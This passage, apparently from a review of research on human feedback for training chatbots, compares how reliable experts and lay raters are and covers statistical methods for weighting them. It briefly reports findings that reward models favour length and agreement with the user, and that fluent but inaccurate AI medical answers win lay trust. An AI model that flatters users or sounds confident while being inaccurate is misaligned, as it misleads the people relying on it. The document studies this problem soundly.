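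4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Each round of estimation updates the raters' estimated accuracies so that the observed labels are at least as probable as before. The method works well when raters' errors are independent, because raters who know the answers then agree with one another more often than raters who guess. But lay raters who share a mistake also agree with one another, and the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

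An invented example shows how badly this can go. One doctor and five lay raters answer ten medical questions:

| Questions | Doctor | Five lay raters | Majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Right | Four right and one wrong, a different one each time | Right |
| 6 | Right | All right | Right |
| 7 | Wrong | All right | Right |
| 8–10 | Right | All wrong | Wrong |

The doctor is right on nine questions and each lay rater on six. But the doctor agrees with the majority on only six, while each lay rater agrees with it on nine. The method therefore starts by estimating the doctor's accuracy at 60% and each lay rater's at 90%, the reverse of their true accuracies. This gives each lay rater a weight of 2.20 and the doctor 0.41, so the next round produces the same wrong answers to questions 8 to 10, and further rounds barely change the estimates.

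A better starting guess wouldn't solve the problem. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and five people rarely make the same three mistakes that way, so the false estimates make the ten questions' labels tens of thousands of times more probable than the true accuracies do. More questions of the same kind would strengthen the false conclusion. The developer needs outside information, such as gold labels that cover the misleading questions. Gold labels for questions 1 to 6 alone would put each lay rater's accuracy at 83%.

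Huang and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, including domain experts. They estimated each rater's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.646. Most of the very low estimates were for people who had labelled only a few pairs. The method treated 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and removed them from the training data. Among the remaining pairs, it gave more weight to those on which reliable raters agreed.

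Chatbots trained this way usually did better on automated benchmarks than those with ordinary training, though some results were slightly worse. One version of Meta's Llama 3 won 46.6% of its comparisons with an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary training. It won 42.5% when the researchers kept the extra influence for agreement but dropped the reliability estimates.

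It isn't clear how much of the gain came from identifying good raters. The method also helped on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, which has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but such "raters" can't have medical knowledge. Removing doubtful pairs may explain part of the improvement. In both datasets, raters get high reliability scores by often agreeing with the estimated consensus, so an expert who corrects a widespread error could score badly.

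### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula

Researchers can add a term for the rater to the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying the gap between two answers' scores by a number β for each rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

With β = 1, this is the standard formula. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with β = 3 chooses A 95% of the time. Raters with a higher β also have more influence on the scores during training. For a given pair, β times the difference in scores is the log-odds weight from earlier.

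In the tablets case, counting each doctor's label two and a half times was enough to reverse the learned preference, and giving doctors a β 2.5 times the lay raters' has the same effect. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets 5.4 times the weight of a lay rater who is right 60% of the time, which would be more than enough. So the developer could keep its mostly lay pool and still train the chatbot to tell people not to stop taking their tablets without advice, provided it didn't estimate the doctors' β from how often they agree with the pool.

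One β per rater is still too simple, because expertise depends on the question. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with both the rater and the question. They simulated four teachers with different specialities, who compared short clips of behaviour in two simulated control tasks, one where software learned to balance a pole on a cart and one where it learned to make a two-legged figure walk.

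Final scores averaged 396 for balancing and 259 for walking when the training procedure picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 756 and 890 when it always picked the teacher with the highest β. The balancing results varied a lot between the five runs, but the improvement in walking was large and fairly stable. This suggests that sending each question to the right specialist can help far more than treating all raters alike.

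However, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the procedure the true β values, which no developer has for real people. They also found that some comparisons fall outside every teacher's speciality. A human equivalent might be whether a particular illness entitles someone to a disability payment, which neither a doctor nor a lawyer can fully judge.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) observes that reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to raters who can't judge the answers accurately because they lack knowledge or time, or have cognitive biases. It proposes changing the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how closely a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater really values. In a test where raters were likely to make mistakes, the resulting model gave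 more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling the rater's beliefs, so that a choice based on a false belief can still be informative. Suppose a lay rater recommends stopping the tablets because they think normal readings mean a cure. A developer who knows this can infer that the rater wants patients to avoid unnecessary medicine, not that the rater is indifferent to strokes. This resembles Yudkowsky's treatment of the person who mistakes bleach for water, and in both cases the difficulty is working out what the person believes.

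### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate one number per rater during training and allow it to be negative. They call the number trust, and it takes the place of β in the formula. If a rater consistently prefers the worse option, their trust becomes negative and the procedure reverses their labels. The method doesn't need two raters to label the same pair, because all the labels train one shared reward model. It works as follows:

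1. Set the reward model to give every option a score of 0, and give every rater the same small positive trust.
2. Take a batch of comparisons and calculate the score gaps.
3. Rescale the trust values so that the largest is 1 or −1.
4. Hold trust fixed and adjust the reward model to predict the raters' choices better, giving little weight to raters whose trust is near zero.
5. Hold the scores fixed and adjust trust. It rises for raters whose choices agree with the scores and falls for those whose choices oppose them.
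6. Repeat from step 2 with new comparisons.

The formula alone can't determine which raters are reliable. Reversing every score and every trust value together leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. Starting the scores at zero selects one version, because every rater then has equal influence on the first adjustment and the larger group determines its direction.

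In simulations with three reliable raters and one who favoured the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who favoured the worse option, it found the wrong direction every time. When it started from large random scores instead, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority.

The researchers also trained simulated robots with four raters, one of whom systematically reversed their preferences. In a task of sweeping an object into a target, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, and the best rival robust method about half as often. Training that weighted all raters equally almost never succeeded. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing a rater who chose at random with one who reversed their preferences raised the average score from 263 to 533. This fits the log-odds table, where a consistently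 wrong rater is informative, unlike a random one. A rater who reversed only some choices was less useful, and the method gave them a trust value near zero.

All these raters were simulated, and the researchers knew which ones were wrong. In a real pool where lay raters share an error, the doctors' labels could be the ones reversed. Suppose a developer sends raters only questions on which lay raters share a false belief, like questions 8 to 10 above. The doctor would oppose the majority every time and get negative trust. Each correct medical judgment would then push the chatbot towards the wrong answer, which would do more damage than ignoring the doctor. On a broader mix of questions, the doctor would probably agree with the majority often enough to avoid this, but would still have too little influence on the medical ones. For future work, Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust vary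 with the context and using outside evidence to fix its direction.

### What anonymous labels can't reveal

All these methods except the makeshift one for HelpSteer2 require a record of which rater gave which label. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how much a developer loses without this information. They consider several types of user, each with its own scores for the answers, and a developer who wants the answer with the highest average score across all users.

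One of their examples has two types. For 90% of users, answer 2 is slightly better than answer 1, by 0.5 points. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and score it 10.5 points lower. On the Bradley–Terry formula, 56% of anonymous choices go to answer 2. A population in which everyone prefers answer 2 by 0.24 points would produce the same percentage:

| Population | Choices for answer 2 | Average score gap in favour of answer 2 |
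|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers answer 2 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% slightly prefer it and 10% find it offensive | 56% | −0.60 |

The average favours answer 2 in one population and answer 1 in the other, but the developer sees the same data in both cases. More labels of this kind would make the 56% more precise but wouldn't help the developer tell which population the data came from.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two answers and two types of user. One of their proofs multiplies everyone's scores by a large number, say 100, then adds indifferent users until the original population is 1% of the total. The average scores stay the same, but nearly all the choices now come from users who choose at random. With larger multipliers, the data become almost pure noise, although the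 correct ranking hasn't changed.

Standard training on anonymous data instead ranks answers by how often a random user prefers them to a random alternative. This can favour answers that nobody likes much. In another of the paper's examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins, even though the long and short ones have higher average scores. Adding an alternative that is nobody's favourite can also change the ranking.

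Even a little information about raters helps. If the developer knows which two comparisons came from the same person, it can estimate how much users differ and partly correct the training. If every type of rater labels every pair, the developer can learn the best policy exactly. But with more than three types, methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons can do this only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this but costs more. A developer that hires both doctors and lay raters should therefore at least record which group each label came from, since it can't recover this later.

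The average itself is questionable because the Bradley–Terry formula turns consistent choices into a large gap between the answers' scores, even if raters care little about which answer wins. Almost everyone can pick the answer with fewer spelling mistakes, but few would call the difference important. Raters who find an answer offensive may care far more, even if their choices are no more consistent.

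### When no answer is correct

The main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, is that one alternative is objectively correct. The log-odds weights require the same assumption, because p is the probability that a rater picks the correct answer. But there is no objectively correct answer to whether a patient exhausted by the tablets should accept a higher risk of a stroke. For that question, p is undefined for both the doctor and the lay raters, so the weights cannot be calculated.

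The software will produce weights even when raters differ in their values. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct. When values differ, a rater's estimated reliability measures how closely they agree with the prevailing view, so a low score is not evidence of a mistake. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a persistent dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view. The exhausted patients in a mostly healthy pool could hold such a view.

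The weights do apply to Coyne's questions about what a community thinks. If a survey shows whether most patients find a reply kind, the developer can measure how accurately doctors and lay raters each predict the result and weight them accordingly. But the survey can't show that the patients who disagree with the majority are mistaken.

If the developer wants to preserve the disagreement, it can train several reward models so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that even a small set of models can represent varied preferences accurately. The developer still has to decide how many of the models should represent doctors and how many should represent patients. Measuring accuracy can't settle this, because it is a question of how much say each group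 should have.

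## Experts and lay raters judging the same outputs

Researchers can measure how much the choice of raters changes the labels by having experts and lay raters judge the same outputs, even when nobody knows how accurate the raters are. The two groups give nearly the same answers on some tasks and very different answers on others.

### Early studies of headlines and translations

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, six experts and ten workers scored each of 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and fear, and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers correlated each expert's scores with the average of the other experts' scores, then compared the workers with the same experts.

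Across the six emotions, the average correlation was 0.58 for a single expert and 0.42 for a single worker. Averaging several workers' scores cancelled some of their errors, and four workers together did as well as one expert. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. On fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert. The workers' 7,000 scores cost $2 in total.

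Four lay raters were enough to match one expert at judging emotion in headlines, far fewer than the 40 or so in the earlier invented medical example. The experts had less of an advantage because most adults can already tell that a headline is sad.

Workers were scored on their agreement with experts, so they lost marks whenever they were right and the experts were wrong. This happened in another of the tasks, which asked for the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The workers' majority differed from the experts' gold label only once, by nine votes to one, and the gold label was wrong because it classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

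Results for translation were less encouraging. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected ten German translations of a set of English news articles and ten English translations of a set of Chinese ones. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same sentences from 0 to 6 for meaning and grammar.

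The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers did not, as these scores for some of the translations from Chinese show:

| Translation | Crowdworkers' score and rank | Professionals' score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
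| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The crowdworkers scored the machine translation higher than the human one in six of the 16 possible pairings of two human and eight machine translations.

For German, the professionals and crowdworkers ordered only 3 of the 45 possible pairs differently. Two of those pairs involved a human translation whose author had deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

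The crowdworkers also saw much smaller differences in quality. Their average scores for the German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. One crowdworker and three professionals scored each sentence, so the crowdworkers' data contained more random error. But each average covered about 1,400 passages, so most of that error should have cancelled out.

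A separate group of professionals marked every error in the translations instead of giving an overall score, and their rankings mostly agreed with the first group's. Most of the serious errors they found were errors of meaning, which are easy to miss in a fluent sentence unless the rater checks it closely against the original. Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal when machine translation is poor, but that the signal may disappear as translation improves.

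### Two pools and 10,461 comparisons

Chatbot answers are harder to compare than translations because there is no original text to check them against. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines MultiPref, the dataset that Huang and colleagues used to test their estimates of rater reliability. For each of its 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged the same pair of answers, and each rater could favour either answer or call a tie. The answers came from six models.

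Each pool had only two raters, so it had a clear verdict only when they agreed. Jha's main analysis therefore uses the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie and the other chose a winner.

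The pools disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. By one of Jha's measures, which covers all the comparisons, their labels differed on 51% of comparisons in the first group and 48% in the second.

The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha does not give the same figure for the crowdworkers, but the other results allow a rough estimate. The two crowdworkers agreed with each other on 2,885 (55%) of the about 5,220 comparisons on which the two experts agreed. They probably agreed less often on the comparisons that divided the experts, so their overall rate was probably somewhat below 55%. Neither pool was clearly more consistent. MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters in the same group would not vary, and had left the question for later research.

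The 9.2% is hard to interpret because raters within each pool disagree so often that two pairs from the same pool would sometimes choose opposite winners too. If, on every comparison, 66% of people preferred one answer, 17% preferred the other and 17% called a tie, any two people would agree 49% of the time (0.66² + 0.17² + 0.17²), about as often as MultiPref's experts did. If two pairs of raters were drawn from this single population, then on the comparisons where the two raters within each pair agreed, the pairs would give different labels 21% of the time and choose opposite winners 10% of the time.

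These figures are close to Jha's, although nobody in the example is an expert. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, and including some easy ones would lower both figures, so MultiPref's two pools probably differ. But chance could account for much of the 9.2%. A fair test would compare that rate with the reversal rate between two pairs of experts or two pairs of crowdworkers, which Jha does not report.

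Jha also analysed MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, on which the benchmark's authors and outside experts had judged the same answers. Each group was unanimous on 246 items. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. These two groups of specialists chose opposite winners almost as often as experts and crowdworkers did on MultiPref.

### How the tie-breaking rule changes the figures

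A researcher who wants to use all 10,461 comparisons needs a rule for giving a pool one label when its two raters disagree. Jha tried several. Under the rule "A, then B, then tie", for example, the pool's label is A if either rater chose A, and B if one chose B and the other called a tie.

| Rule when a pool's two raters disagree | Pools' labels differ | Pools choose opposite winners | Models that change rank |
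|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The share of comparisons in which the two pools chose opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how it is calculated, even though the raters' judgments are the same. If every split within a pool counts as a tie, the pools can choose opposite winners only when both are unanimous. They did so in about 265 comparisons, which make up 9.2% of the 2,885 where both pools were unanimous and 2.5% of all 10,461.

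The 29.8% is so high because a single vote for A decides a pool's label under that rule. If both experts choose B and the crowdworkers split between A and B, the rule records opposite winners, even though three of the four raters chose B. Jha argues that 9.2% is a floor because unanimous comparisons are easier. That is plausible for real differences of opinion, but some of the 9.2% is probably due to chance.

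Only the last rule changes the ranking of the models. Jha treats this change as an artefact, because the labels in MultiPref favour B over A by 1.78 to 1 and the mirror-image rule leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Why the six models kept their places

Under the other rules, Jha ranked the six models in the same order with either pool's labels. The order can stay the same despite many reversals because a model's rank depends on its overall win rate, and reversals in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose the pools choose opposite winners in 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons. If switching from experts to crowdworkers turns 50 of its losses into wins and 42 of its wins into losses, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

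In MultiPref, switching between expert and lay raters changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Each model was in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so chance alone would typically change its win rate by about a point. The shifts of 2 or 3 points therefore suggest, more strongly than the reversals do, that the two groups have somewhat different preferences.

Two neighbouring models swap places only if switching rater pools raises the lower one's score, relative to the higher one's, by more than the gap between them. The gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping, although it did not swap.

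Longer rankings have smaller gaps. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have a 19.9% chance of swapping. There are nine such pairs, so if they are independent the chance of at least one swap is:

1 − (1 − 0.199)⁹ = 0.86

With 20 models it is above 0.999. Public rankings often include more than 20 models, many with nearly equal scores, so changing the raters would almost certainly reorder some of them.

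The exact figure of 0.86 is less certain, because the estimated size of the shifts comes from only six models and the result that seems to support the formula looks like a coincidence. The formula gives a 28% chance of at least one swap among six evenly spaced models, and Jha finds it reassuring that resampling MultiPref's comparisons also changed the ranking 28% of the time. But the real models weren't evenly spaced, and one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%. Even so, if the shifts were only half as large, a ranking of 20 models would still be very likely to change.

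Jha suggests that differences between rater pools matter more for anything that uses labels one comparison at a time, including reward models, but did not train a reward model to test this. Chance reversals should also partly cancel out in training, but consistent differences, such as a preference for warmer answers, would not.

### AI judges agree more with the crowd

Many developers now use language models, called AI judges, to compare answers in place of human raters. They often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure depends partly on which people they ask. Jha had three AI judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, compare 2,500 pairs of answers from MultiPref, with each pair shown in both orders.

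| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

These figures cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. On all pairs, the main measure Jha had chosen in advance, the lean towards the crowd was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could have been due to chance. Answer order and output format affected the verdicts more. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. When Jha changed only the output format, one judge gave the same verdict as before on just 47% of 500 pairs.

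One possible explanation is that the judges were trained on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no training records and could not check.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each choose between two chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field. Ten lay people per field and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Disagreement among the experts can't fully explain the gap, since the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

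When the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with the real experts rose by 4 points and its agreement with lay raters fell by 4. The original gaps of 16 and 20 points amount to only four and five questions out of 25, so their exact size is uncertain.

The raters' written reasons help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts often wanted a short answer that a worried patient could take in.

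Expertise also varies among experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that answer research questions with long, referenced reports. They hired five people with advanced degrees, mostly in computer science. In one experiment, four of them judged reports on 20 existing questions they had picked as within or near their expertise. In another, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately and judged the resulting reports. The same person could be a near-expert in the first experiment and a deep expert in the second.

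An AI judge agreed with the near-experts' overall preferences 65% of the time and with the deep experts' 57% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges are closer to near-experts than to deep experts. But the percentages come from 60 and 75 comparisons, on different questions, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The study also had no lay raters.

A follow-up hints at how depth of knowledge might matter. The researchers showed the experts passages whose relevance the AI judge had rated differently than they had, along with any reasons it had given. The experts deferred to the AI judge more often on questions near their field than on questions they had written themselves, where they were more likely to call the difference subjective.

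### Trained writers and general readers

Trained writers and general readers differed sharply in a study of literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In the study, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, and three chatbots did the same from identical instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

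In a second round, the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The results changed considerably:

| Comparison with a human passage | Trained writers who chose the AI passage | General readers who chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary chatbot, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
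| Chatbot trained on the author, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Chatbot trained on the author, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme than percentages do. If a share p of choices goes to the AI passage, their odds ratio is (p / (1 − p))². The 27% in the table corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13, which they describe as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing, but the trained writers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

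The more confidently an AI-detection program identified a passage as machine-written, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not mark such passages down. The detector flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary chatbots but only 3% of those from chatbots trained on an author's books. Trained writers also preferred the AI's work once the signs of machine writing had largely gone.

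The gap between general readers and trained writers therefore depended on which chatbots' outputs they were judging. When they judged which passage was better written, the gap was about 30 points for the ordinary chatbots and 12 for the specially trained ones. A developer who had tested only the specially trained chatbots might have concluded that general readers were an adequate substitute for trained writers.

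The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the ordinary chatbots' passages, the writers' kappa was 0.41, while the general readers' was 0.08, barely above chance. The general readers still showed a steady preference for the AI, so they were not simply clicking at random. They also had to explain their choices, and the researchers screened the explanations for signs of carelessness. Chakrabarty and colleagues attributed the low agreement to varied tastes.

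The trained writers' greater agreement doesn't show that they have better taste. They came from a few similar programmes and, like Mill's competent judges, may share biases. They had also written the human passages, so the study compared chatbot prose with the kind of prose these judges write. The general readers' preferences may be more useful to a company selling novels to the public, while a company that wants to help novelists improve has more reason to consult the trained writers.

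### Medical answers that sound right

Medical advice, unlike literary prose, can be wrong even if everyone likes it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

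The researchers then selected 30 answers from each group and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. In one experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten of these answers without being told the source, imagining that they were the patient:

| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
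| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Likelihood of following the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. In a separate experiment, people guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right only about half the time.

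Lay readers evidently had trouble noticing what concerned the physicians, and the ratings for ease of understanding suggest one reason. The doctors on HealthTap often wrote hurried notes with spelling mistakes, while GPT-3 wrote clean, orderly sentences. In one example, a doctor advising on how to tape fingers for American football warned that tape can tighten until it cuts off circulation. The AI's tidier answer left this out, and a reader who didn't already know about the danger would not notice the omission.

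However, the physicians' grades are an imperfect standard. An answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so the group included doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones. The graders also knew they were reading AI answers. When three of them later graded the doctors' answers, still knowing the sources, they rated the AI answers significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians who did not know the sources found no significant difference. The two groups contained different people, but general strictness would not explain the different results, because a stricter group would have marked down both kinds of answer.

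Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the physicians distrusted AI. If so, lay participants who called them valid were sometimes right. Shekar and colleagues still have good reason to worry, because participants rated the low-accuracy answers nearly as highly as the high-accuracy ones. But how much of the gap between lay and physician judgments comes from lay readers' mistakes is less certain than the study's title implies. A developer repeating the test with a current model should hide the source of the answers from the physicians too.

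### What each group looks for

Ratings show that experts and lay raters differ but give little indication of why. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Instead of rating answers, each participant read three requests in their field and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three chatbot answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

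The experts often wrote criteria that required their training. For a request about breakfast cereal, a dietitian set limits for added sugar, fibre and protein, while a lay participant asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, a dietitian gave a formula for how much to drink, while a lay participant wanted the answer to explain what the disease is. Someone newly diagnosed might need that explanation, even though the dietitian did not.

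The maths teachers wrote specific criteria about how students learn. One wanted a hint to stop after the first step until the student had completed it. Five AI models also wrote criteria, and one from GPT-4o required a breakdown of the next steps.

These are the average numbers of criteria that participants in the nutrition group wrote on four topics:

| Topic | Dietitians, before reading answers | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
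|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts focus on what an answer should contain and lay users on how it presents the information. The figures from before either group had read any answers fit this conclusion well, although lay users also cared about content and wrote slightly more criteria about dietary information than the dietitians did. After reading real answers, however, the dietitians wrote more criteria about being easy to understand than the lay users did.

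The most consistent difference in the table is about safety. No lay user wrote a criterion about unsafe diets at either stage. After reading an answer that recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Lay users read the same answers and added requests for calorie figures and tips on sticking to a diet.

With only five people in each group, the averages are rough. A list of criteria also doesn't show how someone would weigh one criterion against another. A lay user who never thought of diet safety might still reject an unsafe diet if a dietitian pointed out the danger.

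### Finding out who is right

Experts and lay raters differed little when they scored the emotion in headlines, but widely when they judged literary prose by ordinary chatbots. Lay raters also did badly at spotting fluent mistranslations and doubtful medical advice. Noticing those faults takes knowledge or close checking, while anyone can see that the text is fluent.

A gap between experts' and lay raters' judgments doesn't by itself show which group is right. In Snow and colleagues' study, most workers disagreed with the gold label on an item about the Egyptian president, and they appeared to be wrong until someone reread the passage. Counting the people on each side doesn't settle the matter either, because members of the same group can make the same mistake.

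Disagreements between experts and lay raters can sometimes be checked against evidence outside both groups' judgments, like the key in Hume's barrel of wine. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study had to mark each error in the text, so another reader of both languages can look at the marked words and see whether the meaning is wrong. The marked errors make a stronger case against the crowd's ranking than a second set of overall scores would have. Medical claims can be checked against research on patients, though Shekar and colleagues relied on physicians' opinions instead. It is hard to say what an outside check would be for the quality of a literary passage.

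A developer could use disagreements between experts and lay raters to decide what to check. In MultiPref, both experts preferred one response and both lay raters preferred the other on only about 265 comparisons, few enough for a small team to read in full. If the choice depended on a fact, the team could look it up and learn which pair was wrong. Disagreements over tone, length or how much risk to accept would reflect a real difference in preferences between the two groups, or perhaps just a chance split among four people.

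## Disagreement among experts, among lay raters and within one rater

Experts often disagree among themselves, and so do lay raters, which makes the two groups harder to compare. In MultiPref, the two experts who judged each comparison gave different labels about half the time. Some raters also give very different scores to the same answer on different occasions. A developer who follows the experts still has to decide what to do when they disagree with one another, and the right response depends on why they disagree.

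### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to score chatbot answers about mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages that someone with a condition such as depression, psychosis or an eating disorder might send, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Each of them then scored all 360 answers alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), on eight factors. Six of the factors were:

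| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
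| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually call an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor, and all eight factors fell below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might encourage suicide or self-harm, but the paper's table shows slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for answers that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. So the psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics, but only by about a seventh of a point.

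The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists, who described three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm even if they offered little else. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not seek help again. C emphasized culture and how little a chatbot knows about a user's circumstances.

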